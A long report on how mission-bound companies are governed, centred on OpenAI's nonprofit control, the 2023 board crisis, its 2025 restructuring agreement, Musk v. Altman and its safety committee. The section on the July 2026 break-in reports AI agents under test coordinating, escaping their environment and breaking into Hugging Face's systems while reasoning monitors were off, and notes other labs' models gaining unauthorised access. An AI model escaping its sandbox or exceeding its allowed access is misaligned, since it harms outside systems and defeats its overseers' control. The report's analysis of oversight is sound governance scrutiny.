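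The attorney general had authority over the trust because it was a charity, and he used it to change a very costly decision. But it is doubtful that he served the purpose in the trust's founding document, which was to educate children. He protected the jobs of people who could vote for him. Public officials can make a purpose enforceable, but they may also interpret it to suit their own priorities.

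The Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk has a similar structure. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds shares with extra votes, which let it appoint a majority of the directors whom shareholders elect. The foundation has four objectives: to give the company a stable base, and to support medical research, hospital research on diabetes in Denmark, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes. It meets the first mainly by keeping control, which rules out a hostile takeover. It funds the other three with money from Novo Nordisk. According to Fried and Reiter, scholars of Danish foundations find that the company maximises its cash flow much as its competitors do.

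The foundation does sometimes disagree with the company's board. In October 2025, after a steep fall in the share price, the chairman, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced that they would leave because the foundation wanted a faster and wider change of directors than they did. The foundation's chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over from Lund. Investors could reasonably dislike the way this happened, but the dispute was about how to compete in the market for obesity drugs, and neither side proposed giving up sales for the public good.

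These examples are only partly reassuring for an AI company whose purpose is to benefit everyone. A foundation that needs dividends will protect a company's independence and long-term earnings. It has no particular reason to stop the company from releasing a profitable but dangerous product, unless the danger also threatens those earnings.

### Patagonia and companies without investors

Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, avoided the conflict by having no outside investors. In 2022 the founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave all the voting shares to a new trust set up to protect the company's values. They gave all the non-voting shares, about 98% of the total, to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that fights environmental damage. Patagonia pays the collective whatever profit it does not reinvest, which the company expected to be around $100 million a year. The family still guides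 all three organisations.

If the trustees decide to use a more expensive fabric or close shops on a busy shopping day, the collective receives less money, but no pension fund or venture capitalist loses any. Nobody outside the trust and the collective has the standing or the motive to sue the trustees over such a decision. The German engineering group Bosch has a similar structure. A charitable foundation holds about 94% of its equity, and a separate trust holds 93% of the votes.

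The founders of these companies could do this because they were willing to give away a fortune and their businesses already earned enough to fund their own growth. Craigslist's owners had similar freedom until one shareholder sold his stake to eBay. A company that has to raise tens of billions of dollars to train its next model cannot copy the arrangement, because its investors will want something in return.

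### Britain's limit on what investors can take

A community interest company, or CIC, can have investors, but there are limits on what they can take out of it. Parliament created the form in a 2004 Act for businesses that want to serve a community without becoming charities. Tens of thousands now exist, most of them small, including nurseries, sports clubs and local transport services. The founders write the company's purpose. To register, the company must satisfy a regulator that a reasonable person might consider its activities to benefit the community, and this test is easy to pass.

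The law is much stricter about money, and it relies on two rules.

- **Asset lock.** A CIC may not transfer its property for less than full market value, unless the transfer benefits the community or the recipient is a charity or another body under the same kind of lock. If the company closes, it pays its debts and returns to shareholders at most what they paid in for their shares. Anything left goes to another locked body.
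- **Dividend cap.** A CIC that has shares can pay private investors no more than 35% of its distributable profits in total. From a profit of £1 million, they could receive at most £350,000.

Together these rules remove most of the reward for abandoning the mission. A buyer who acquired a CIC cheaply and raised its prices could take only about a third of the extra profit as dividends, and could not take its land or buildings out of the company. The owners cannot vote to turn it into an ordinary company. They can convert it into a charity or dissolve it, but the assets stay locked either way. By comparison, holders of a simple majority of a Delaware PBC's shares can vote to drop its status.

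The CIC regulator can also remove directors and appoint new ones. It can bring a lawsuit in the company's own name, which the directors of Ben & Jerry's turned out to have no power to do. In practice it supervises lightly, relying on complaints and the report each CIC must publish every year.

The lock controls where the money goes but does little to control how the company behaves. A CIC could run a nursery carelessly or pay its managers too much without breaking either rule, although the regulator might object to the pay. The protection also makes it harder to raise capital, because investors who can never sell the business for what it is worth, and who share at most a third of the profit, will not put in much money unless they care about the cause.

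### How long foundation-owned companies last

Denmark has enough foundation-owned companies for researchers to study them as a group. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, and three colleagues compared them with other Danish companies in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018). The foundation-owned companies changed their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. According to the figures usually quoted from this research, a foundation-owned company has about a 60% chance of lasting forty years, compared with about 10% for other companies.

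Much of that gap probably reflects which companies are given to foundations. Founders seldom give away a business until it is large and profitable, often near the end of their lives. A firm that goes bankrupt in its third year counts as an ordinary company that failed, because nobody had the chance to put it under a foundation. Adjusting for size and age removes only part of the difference, because a founder who is planning for the next century may have run an unusually cautious company all along. A fairer comparison would follow similar companies from the day one of them passed to a foundation.

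An ordinary company also drops out of survival records when a competitor buys it, even if the price is excellent and the factories stay open. A foundation whose charter requires it to keep its company will refuse such offers, so the company survives almost by definition. Its survival is good evidence that the restriction on selling works, but it does not show that the company is better run.

Research on performance is a more useful answer to investors who fear that self-appointed owners will waste their money. Earlier studies found that foundation-owned companies did about as well as others. Henry Hansmann of Yale and Thomsen then examined 121 Danish companies owned by 110 foundations. They found that companies did better when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's managers, for instance when the two had fewer members in common. Most of these foundations depend on their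 companies' dividends, so the finding applies to guardians who want profit, and there is no comparable body of evidence on guardians whose task is to turn profit down.

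## OpenAI as a charity, 2015 to 2025

The Danish foundations need their companies to make money, but OpenAI's founders set up their nonprofit to put humanity's interest first even if the business never earned anything. Charity law bound the nonprofit to that purpose for ten years, and it imposes much stricter duties than the PBC statute. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors fired CEO Sam Altman against the wishes of staff and investors, and he was reinstated within five days.

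### Charity law and the founding purpose

In return for tax exemption, a charity must use everything it owns for its stated purpose. It can pay fair salaries and sell assets at a fair price, but it cannot hand out profits. OpenAI's founders accepted these terms in their 2015 certificate, which is included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017). The certificate makes the organisation's property "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes and bars any of its income or assets from benefiting a private person. If OpenAI closed, whatever remained after paying its debts would have to go to another charity or to a government for public use.

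A charity has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties to its purpose. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, usually only another director or the attorney general can sue them for breaching those duties. Delaware's attorney general had authority over OpenAI because the founders incorporated it there, and California's had authority because it operated and held its assets there.

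The founders stated that OpenAI's specific purpose was to fund the "research, development and distribution" of AI technology. They added that the technology would benefit the public and that OpenAI would seek to open-source it "when applicable", which left the directors to decide when to do so. They were more definite with the tax authority. According to Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI wrote in 2016 that it would regularly publish its research, share its software under open-source licences and keep ownership of its intellectual property.

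In 2020 OpenAI amended the certificate, changing its purpose to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under the earlier wording, an attorney general could have checked whether OpenAI funded research, but it may take decades to learn whether AGI has benefited everyone. But the new wording made it clearer that building AGI was only a means. In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI even commits to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, and to assist it instead.

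The nonprofit also has to describe its mission in its yearly tax return. Willison (2026) compared the returns for 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*.

| Return for | What OpenAI wrote or changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Its goal was to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
| 2018 | It dropped the wish to share its plans and capabilities openly |
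| 2021 | It would develop and deploy safe AI itself, where it had previously wanted to "help the world" build it |
| 2022 | It added the word "safely" to its promise to benefit humanity |
| 2024 | It cut everything except the aim of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity |

The 2024 return removed both "safely" and the phrase about financial return. Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed the change when the return came out in November 2025. The change had limited legal significance. Willison points out that the tax authority can use the statement to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission, but the phrase about financial return was never in the 2015 certificate, and the remaining sentence matches the purpose OpenAI adopted in 2020. The phrase was also already doubtful, because OpenAI had kept it in five annual returns after it began taking money from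 investors who hoped for a profit.

### The capped-profit company

Donors gave OpenAI about $130 million in all. By 2017 its founders believed that AGI would take far more money than donations could supply, but they disagreed about where to get it. Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever leaned towards a for-profit affiliate. Elon Musk, one of the largest donors, proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would fund it as a "cash cow". He left the board in February 2018, and in March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, which the nonprofit's board would control.

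Investors and employees in the partnership could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and anything above it would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI set the limit for its first investors at 100 times their money. Microsoft accepted a lower limit, investing $1 billion in July 2019 for rights to at most $20 billion of profit, according to *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2026), a ruling in Musk's later lawsuit. If Microsoft's stake would have earned $50 billion without a limit, Microsoft would have kept $20 billion and the nonprofit would have received $30 billion. If the stake had earned $15 billion, Microsoft would have kept all of it. The nonprofit would therefore receive money above the limit only if OpenAI succeeded on a scale that few companies reach.

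Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021, with a cap of $12 billion, and $10 billion in January 2023, with a cap of $60 billion. Together the three caps came to $92 billion, about seven times what it had put in. *Amoral Drift* gave a far higher total of $1.3 trillion because it wrongly applied the hundredfold limit to all of Microsoft's money. But the 2023 cap was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling about every four years. An OpenAI witness testified that the partnership's overall cap was "north of $250 billion", and that investors would receive this much before the nonprofit shared in what was left. Investors later valued the company at well over $250 billion, so Musk went too far in calling the cap illusory, though in 2019 the nonprofit's share must have looked very remote.

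OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's obligation to the Charter "always comes first", even if they lost their whole stake as a result. Unlike eBay as a craigslist shareholder, OpenAI's investors had agreed in advance that profit came second, so they would have found it very hard to sue over lost profits.

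OpenAI then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the for-profit company. The nonprofit still had legal control, but everyone who could build or run the technology now worked for a business they could own a stake in. In May 2023 Altman told Congress that this structure kept OpenAI focused on its mission. He pointed out that the nonprofit controlled the company, that most directors were independent and held no equity, and that the nonprofit alone would govern any AGI.

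### Five days in November 2023

The bylaws OpenAI adopted in 2016 let the board remove any officer "with or without cause". No shareholder could overrule the board, because the directors were also the charity's only members and elected one another. In November 2023 the board had six directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who researched AI policy at Georgetown University.

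On Friday 17 November Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their oversight, but they gave no examples. They made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal just before the public did. Brockman resigned from the company that evening.

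On Saturday investors began pressing for Altman's return. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in communication, not from malfeasance or the company's safety practices. Many employees also had money at stake. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at nearly three times the previous year's price, and that sale was now in doubt.

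Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks stalled over who would sit on the board. The directors replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

By the end of Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter to the directors, demanding that they reinstate Altman and resign. The employees wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. They also accused the directors of telling executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever signed too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

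Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined the board. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024. No court or regulator had ordered these changes, and the investors had no vote.

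### Why the board lost

*Amoral Drift* attributes the defeat to "superstakeholders", its term for the engineers and suppliers with a stake in future profits. Ordinary shareholders who dislike a decision can sell their shares without disrupting the business. OpenAI's engineers, however, could leave and take its expertise with them, and other companies were eager to hire them. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman had once said that losing access to Microsoft's servers would leave OpenAI's work "effectively paralyzed". On this account, the directors gave in because they would otherwise have had nothing left to govern. The chapter acknowledges that this account is speculative.

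Others think the board mishandled a management dispute. It produced no evidence, did not prepare the staff or Microsoft, and chose an interim chief executive who sided with Altman. Shear said he had checked the directors' reasoning before he took the job, and that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the removal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. If this view is right, profit did not override the mission in November 2023, because the dispute was about something else.

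Toner rejects that distinction. She has said that the aim was to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". In 2024 she added that Altman had misinformed the board about safety procedures and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A board can hardly oversee a dangerous technology if the chief executive misleads it, so a loss of trust could itself be a safety problem. That argument is reasonable, but the directors did not make it publicly during the five days when it might have persuaded people.

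The directors' poor handling of the dismissal probably explains why the staff were so angry, and equity and Microsoft's offer help explain why their anger was decisive. Altman himself held no equity in the company. The evidence about the staff's motives is thin. Nine in ten employees signed the letter, but an engineer could have signed it out of loyalty to Altman, worry about the share sale or reluctance to be the odd one out. Nobody knows whether the staff would have accepted the dismissal if the directors had shown them a clear danger.

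OpenAI's legal purpose was for AGI to benefit humanity, and Brockman had once said that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI". A director of such a charity has to be willing to consider closing the business. Almost everyone who worked at OpenAI found that idea outrageous, and the employees quoted the remark about destroying the company as proof that the directors were unfit.

### The attempt to end nonprofit control

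On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn its for-profit company into a PBC, which would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would receive shares and spend its money on charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors wanted conventional equity. Altman had shared an earlier restructuring plan with Microsoft in February 2022, which aimed, among other things, to remove the nonprofit "from formal control", according to documents in Gonzalez Rogers's ruling. In May 2023 he praised the nonprofit's control to Congress.

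Charities may sell what they own, and nonprofit hospitals have become for-profit businesses by paying a fair price to a new foundation. If OpenAI's case was similar, the only question was how much the nonprofit should receive. In February 2025, a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and the board rejected the offer.

That April, critics including legal scholars and former OpenAI employees sent the two attorneys general an open letter, Not for Private Gain (2025). It argued that control of a leading AI company did more for the charity's purpose than any sum of money could, and that giving up control would therefore be ultra vires, as Ashbury's contract for a Belgian railway had been. The letter also warned that the attorneys general could enforce the duties of a charity's directors but not a PBC's balancing duty.

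In a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI (2025) answered that its mission had remained its "North Star" and that it had changed its structure to pursue that mission against well-funded commercial competitors. This argument has some merit, because a charity gains little influence over how AGI turns out by controlling a company that has fallen far behind. The argument justifies raising money, but it is less clear why raising money required the nonprofit to give up the final say.

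Bonta had asked OpenAI in December 2024 for information about its plans, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, had told the court hearing Musk's lawsuit that she was reviewing them. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both officials' offices.

The retreat was partial, because OpenAI still planned to create a PBC with ordinary shares and remove the profit cap. Not For Private Gain (2025) called the new plan a possible step in the right direction but asked for details, since "control" might have meant only a shareholder's power to elect directors. Bonta and Jennings settled the details that October. The group's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) described the terms as a substantial improvement, though still contrary to the charitable mission.

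The two officials changed a decision on which a great deal of money depended, without having to sue. The vagueness of OpenAI's purpose hardly mattered, because OpenAI needed to finish the restructuring to satisfy investors, and a lawsuit from either state could have delayed it for years, whoever won. The officials had this leverage only while OpenAI wanted something from them. Neither state stopped OpenAI when it moved its staff and intellectual property out of the nonprofit in 2019.

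### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in federal court in August 2024, when he already owned a competing AI company, xAI. He dropped his fraud claims days before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. He still claimed that Altman, Brockman and the nonprofit had breached a charitable trust, that they and the for-profit company had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped in the breach. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a specific charitable purpose. Musk argued that he had donated about $38 million on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and be open source. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit company and make the defendants return up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

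OpenAI objected that a donor has no standing to enforce a charitable trust. Delaware law supports that view, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, applied California law because OpenAI had its offices and assets there. In January 2026 she held that Musk could sue, even though he had given much of his money through donor-advised funds, accounts that legally own a donation and pass it on as the donor suggests. She relied partly on a 2005 case in which a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and lung surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, and sued when the university failed to appoint anyone qualified. If other judges follow her, large donors will join the very few people who can hold a charity to its purpose. They would still have to prove that they gave for a specific purpose, because a gift for a charity's general use creates no trust. She left it to the trial to determine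 whether Musk had attached the conditions he claimed.

Some of the evidence on the mission was damaging to OpenAI. In September 2017 Altman wrote to Musk that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent similar assurances. That month Brockman asked in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November he wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without Musk. In early 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether the big donors knew of OpenAI's commercial plans. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

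Other documents weakened Musk's case. They showed that he had wanted to attach OpenAI to Tesla, and that Altman had sent him the terms of the for-profit partnership in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019. He had replied to neither. At the trial he said that he had supported having a for-profit arm but not letting it overshadow the charity, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers maintained that he had donated without conditions. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Musk's lawyers cited the events of November 2023 to argue that even OpenAI's board had not trusted Altman.

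The outcome depended on when Musk knew, or should have known, the relevant facts. FindLaw explains that he had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two years to sue over unjust enrichment. Since he filed in August 2024, the trust claim was too late if he knew or should have known before August 2021, and the unjust enrichment claim was too late if he knew or should have known before August 2022. Musk said he understood what was going on only when he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion investment, but in September 2020 he had commented publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

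On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late on both claims. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims "as untimely" (Fortune, 2026). Under the verdict form, which Chakraborty describes in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, the jurors had to skip every remaining question once they had given those two answers. They therefore never decided whether Musk's donations had created a trust, whether anyone had breached it, or whether Microsoft had helped.

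Musk dismissed the result as a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The appeal would be hard to win, because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for this one. California's attorney general, Bonta, has more time to sue than a donor does, since state law gives him ten years to sue over the misuse of a charity's assets. But seven months before the verdict, he had agreed not to oppose the restructuring.

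## OpenAI under its agreement with two attorneys general

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose it. In return, OpenAI accepted about twenty conditions. It had good reason to settle. According to Ebrahim, the $6.6 billion that investors had put in in late 2024 would have turned into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company. California set out its terms in a memorandum of understanding and Delaware in a statement of no objection, and the two documents are nearly identical. OpenAI wrote the most important terms into the certificate of incorporation of its new company, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls that company.

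The memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with the nonprofit is a contract that neither side can end alone, and disputes over it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI therefore cannot leave it by a stockholder vote, the way an ordinary PBC can give up its PBC status. The public is not a party to the contract. The lawyer who signed for the nonprofit was a deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company, which suggests that the nonprofit had little staff of its own.

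### Control without a majority of the shares

The Foundation controls the company through a class of shares called Class N. These shares give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and the right to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, merge, sell material assets or, with some exceptions, create other shares that carry a vote on directors.

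Other investors have some power over the board. According to Not For Private Gain, which studied the certificate, stockholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation owned about 26% of the shares in October 2025, so a removal that it opposed would have needed the votes of about nine-tenths of the rest. On a board of nine, investors could remove at most three directors a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. The threat of removal might make a director more cautious, but it would not give investors control.

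The 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, replaced a much smaller shareholding, reportedly about 2%, and the nonprofit's right to all profit above the investors' caps. Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, hired the investment bank Moelis to help her judge the exchange. Outsiders cannot fully check it because the Foundation also received a warrant, a right to receive more shares later, and OpenAI has not disclosed how many. The Foundation gets these shares only if the company's shares rise at least tenfold in value within fifteen years. Starting from the October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, the company would have to be worth about $5 trillion, before counting new shares. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards the Foundation for favouring speed when caution would serve the public better.

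The nonprofit also lost its exclusive authority over AGI, which Altman had once stressed to Congress. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, which left the nonprofit free not to sell it, but those rights no longer exclude AGI. The Foundation can now influence what happens to AGI only by choosing directors and using its powers over safety and security.

### What the directors may consider

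On most questions, the company's directors have the ordinary balancing duty of a PBC. But on "safety and security issues", the certificate requires them to consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This duty is much stricter than the one the PBC statute imposes.

Suppose OpenAI could release a model today or spend another month testing whether it helps criminals attack computer networks, and the month would cost $500 million in sales. The directors can weigh the lost sales against the benefit of more testing if they treat this as a question of product timing, but if they treat it as a safety issue, they have to ignore the stockholders' loss and consider only which release date is better for humanity.

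Much therefore depends on what counts as a safety and security issue. The memorandum does not define the term, except to include all decisions by members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit's board. This is partly circular, because the SSC's task is to oversee "safety and security processes and practices" in developing and deploying models. The meaning may be clearer in a resolution that the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024 and in a contract between the Foundation and the company. Neither document is public, although OpenAI had to give California a copy of the contract.

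Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked OpenAI to publish both and to say whether the SSC reviewed its Pentagon contract. The group also regrets that the clause does not clearly cover lobbying. Campaigning against a safety law is a decision about safety in the everyday sense, but a company's directors could plausibly say that the clause concerns only models.

A director who considers only the mission also might not put safety first. She could sincerely believe that humanity will be better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful competitors, and that it needs revenue to do so. OpenAI defended its restructuring in much the same way. Under the clause, she may not count stockholders' gains as a reason in themselves, but she may count money as a means to the mission. A judge would find it very hard to tell which she had done.

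The Foundation's own wealth creates a similar difficulty. After a funding round in March 2026, its stake was worth about $190 billion. If halting a release cut the share price by 10%, the Foundation would lose $19 billion, compared with the $1 billion or more it planned to spend over the following year. Because the Foundation is a stockholder, the clause, read literally, requires directors to ignore that loss. They could still present it as a loss to the mission by saying the money would have cured diseases.

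### The committee that can halt a release

The SSC can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release, even when a model passes the company's own risk thresholds. Its chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and must receive the information its directors get. The memorandum doesn't bar the SSC's other members from the company's board.

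Under the memorandum, the company gives the SSC "an effective approval right" by contract. If the right were in the certificate instead, a stockholder or Delaware's attorney general could sue to stop an unapproved release as ultra vires. The Foundation is the obvious party to enforce the contract, but nearly all its directors also run the company that would have broken it. Because the SSC's members are directors of a charity, either attorney general could also, in principle, sue if those members allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons.

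Kolter testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial on 12 May 2026 that the SSC had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more information had delayed a model on many other occasions. He said that the company had not pushed back.

This is the best evidence so far that a legal purpose has affected an AI company's products, but it is weak. OpenAI has not said when the two delays happened, how long they lasted or what worried the SSC. The SSC received its powers in 2024, so one or both delays may have come before the agreement. The lack of pushback might mean that managers respected the SSC's authority, or that it asked only for delays they could easily accept.

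Two delays that met no resistance do not look like the overreach that Fried and Reiter fear from mission guardians. Fried and Reiter add that restraint at one or two companies may do little for society anyway, because competitors without guardians will take the business those companies give up.

### The July 2026 break-in

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the decisions around the incident from press coverage and OpenAI's reports.

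| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| May | A team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not grasp what this meant |
| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to a test and advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 4–7 July | After agents crashed an internal server, the company patched it and resumed its hacking tests |
| Mid-July | The company learned that its agents were behind the attack only after Hugging Face had announced it |
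| 18 August | It announced new safeguards and slower training, with many workloads still paused |
| 28 August | It restarted its largest training run |

Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general secured commitments on "precisely these types of decisions". The subject matter fits, since whether to stop a test that is behaving strangely is plainly a question of safety and security. But the mission-only clause binds directors and members of the SSC, and does not directly bind engineers. If the advice of 27 June never reached a director, nobody bound by the clause decided whether to stop the test.

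For decisions at that level, the SSC's duty is to oversee the company's processes. It might have required staff to report every escape from a test environment, or checked that OpenAI's monitoring software was running. OpenAI has acknowledged that the software that reads its models' written reasoning was not running on these tests. The SSC's power to block a release was no help, because the company had not released the models. But its authority also covers development and measures short of blocking a release, so it could presumably have ordered the company to stop the test if it had known of the danger.

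One would expect the decision to restart the largest training run to reach the board, especially a month after such an incident. If it did, the directors had to disregard the cost to stockholders of idle computers and a later launch. OpenAI has not explained how they decided. It has said that the SSC would oversee its investigation of the incident, but as of September, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the SSC had heard about the earlier escapes.

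The incident does not prove that the clause failed. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing, and Meta is an ordinary corporation with no such clause. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious, because the agents coordinated on a large scale and staff had seen early signs. On the available evidence, OpenAI's unusually strict legal duty did not make its testing visibly safer than that of companies without one.

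### A year of compliance

OpenAI has kept several promises that are easy to check. Its headquarters are still in California, its mission is unchanged, and its Charter is still on its website. Delaware's officials counted the Charter among their main gains, and the California memorandum requires the company to publish it and describes it as the principles the company "will use to execute the Mission". The Charter commits OpenAI to assist a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, but that commitment is not in the certificate, and OpenAI has given little sign of how it would carry it out.

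Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on the company's board as well. OpenAI had a year to ensure that a second director, besides Kolter, served only on the nonprofit's board. In July 2026 it appointed two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. On 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board alone.

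Christiano's appointment satisfies the condition as the Delaware Department of Justice describes it, which is that two of the nonprofit's directors must not serve on the company's board. California's version is more oddly worded. It requires one "current" nonprofit director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could mean that someone already on both boards in October 2025 had to give up a seat. But even the *OpenAI Report Card*, a harsh assessment that critics published for the agreement's first anniversary, accepts that his appointment met the minimum.

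He may matter more for his expertise than for his vote, since two directors cannot outvote nine. The nine have to switch between the company's duty to balance interests and the charity's duty to the mission alone. To address this, the agreement provides for annual training on the difference, given by the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers.

Many directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors with such ties or with investments in OpenAI's market. The chairman, Bret Taylor, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs BNY, two banks that are OpenAI customers. A director whose company is waiting for the next model has a business reason to dislike a delay. The agreement requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but it lets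 the company's board decide who qualifies.

The Report Card also describes a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the agreement. Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all owned stock in Cerebras at the time, and the Report Card calls the deal part of a pattern of "self-dealing". The shareholdings are a clear conflict of interest, but they do not show that any of the men influenced the terms for personal gain.

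#### Staff for oversight

The SSC consists of part-time directors who oversee a company with thousands of employees. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help these directors. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March, mainly to give out grants, and had no chief executive. Taylor testified at the trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

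The agreement makes the Foundation responsible for much of this, though critics tend to blame the company. The company must supply, free of charge, the staff and technology that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what it needs, the Foundation's board decides. So Kolter's colleagues could ask for twenty engineers to work for the SSC, and the company would have little ground to refuse. Either they have not asked, or OpenAI has kept the arrangement private.

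The SSC has no staff of its own, so it has to rely on what the company's safety teams tell it. According to the Report Card, OpenAI dissolved four such teams over about two years, the last shortly before the Hugging Face incident. The company may have moved their work elsewhere, but these reorganisations make it harder for a part-time committee to know whom to ask.

#### The Preparedness Framework

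OpenAI decides whether a model is safe enough to release under its Preparedness Framework, which it last updated in April 2025. It had promised to review the framework at least once a year. In September 2026 the text still described the old corporate structure and did not mention the SSC's power to require safeguards beyond the framework's thresholds.

OpenAI had also planned to update the framework before any model reached the highest risk level, "Critical", because it had not yet specified safeguards for such a model. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI gave its Astra model that rating for hacking in *Path to Astra*. With suitable tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had promised a revised framework two weeks earlier but had not yet published one, so it was choosing safeguards for Astra while still writing the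 rules for them. It had, however, paused some of the work on Astra until its security improved.

None of this clearly breaches the agreement, which refers to risk thresholds but does not require OpenAI to keep the framework current. California's AI safety law, SB 53, has more direct force because it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a developer breaks its own published safety framework. But in May 2026 OpenAI wrote a separate document to comply with that law, the Frontier Governance Framework, and the state cannot fine OpenAI for breaking the stricter promises in its other framework. According to Not For Private Gain, the new document omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level, and it mostly covers models that OpenAI offers to outsiders, so it would largely not have applied to the July incident.

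#### The first mission report

The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission "at least annually", a stricter requirement than the one in Delaware's statute. Not For Private Gain had found no report by September 2026, and none appears to have come out by early December, more than thirteen months after the restructuring. The memorandum doesn't give a date for the first report, so OpenAI could argue about when the year began, but on the natural reading the report is late.

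The agreement also lets the company decide what the report contains, so a report on medical discoveries and user numbers might satisfy the wording without revealing anything about the SSC. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to cover, among other things, when the SSC has used its powers, what it learned about the July incident, and how OpenAI interprets "safety and security".

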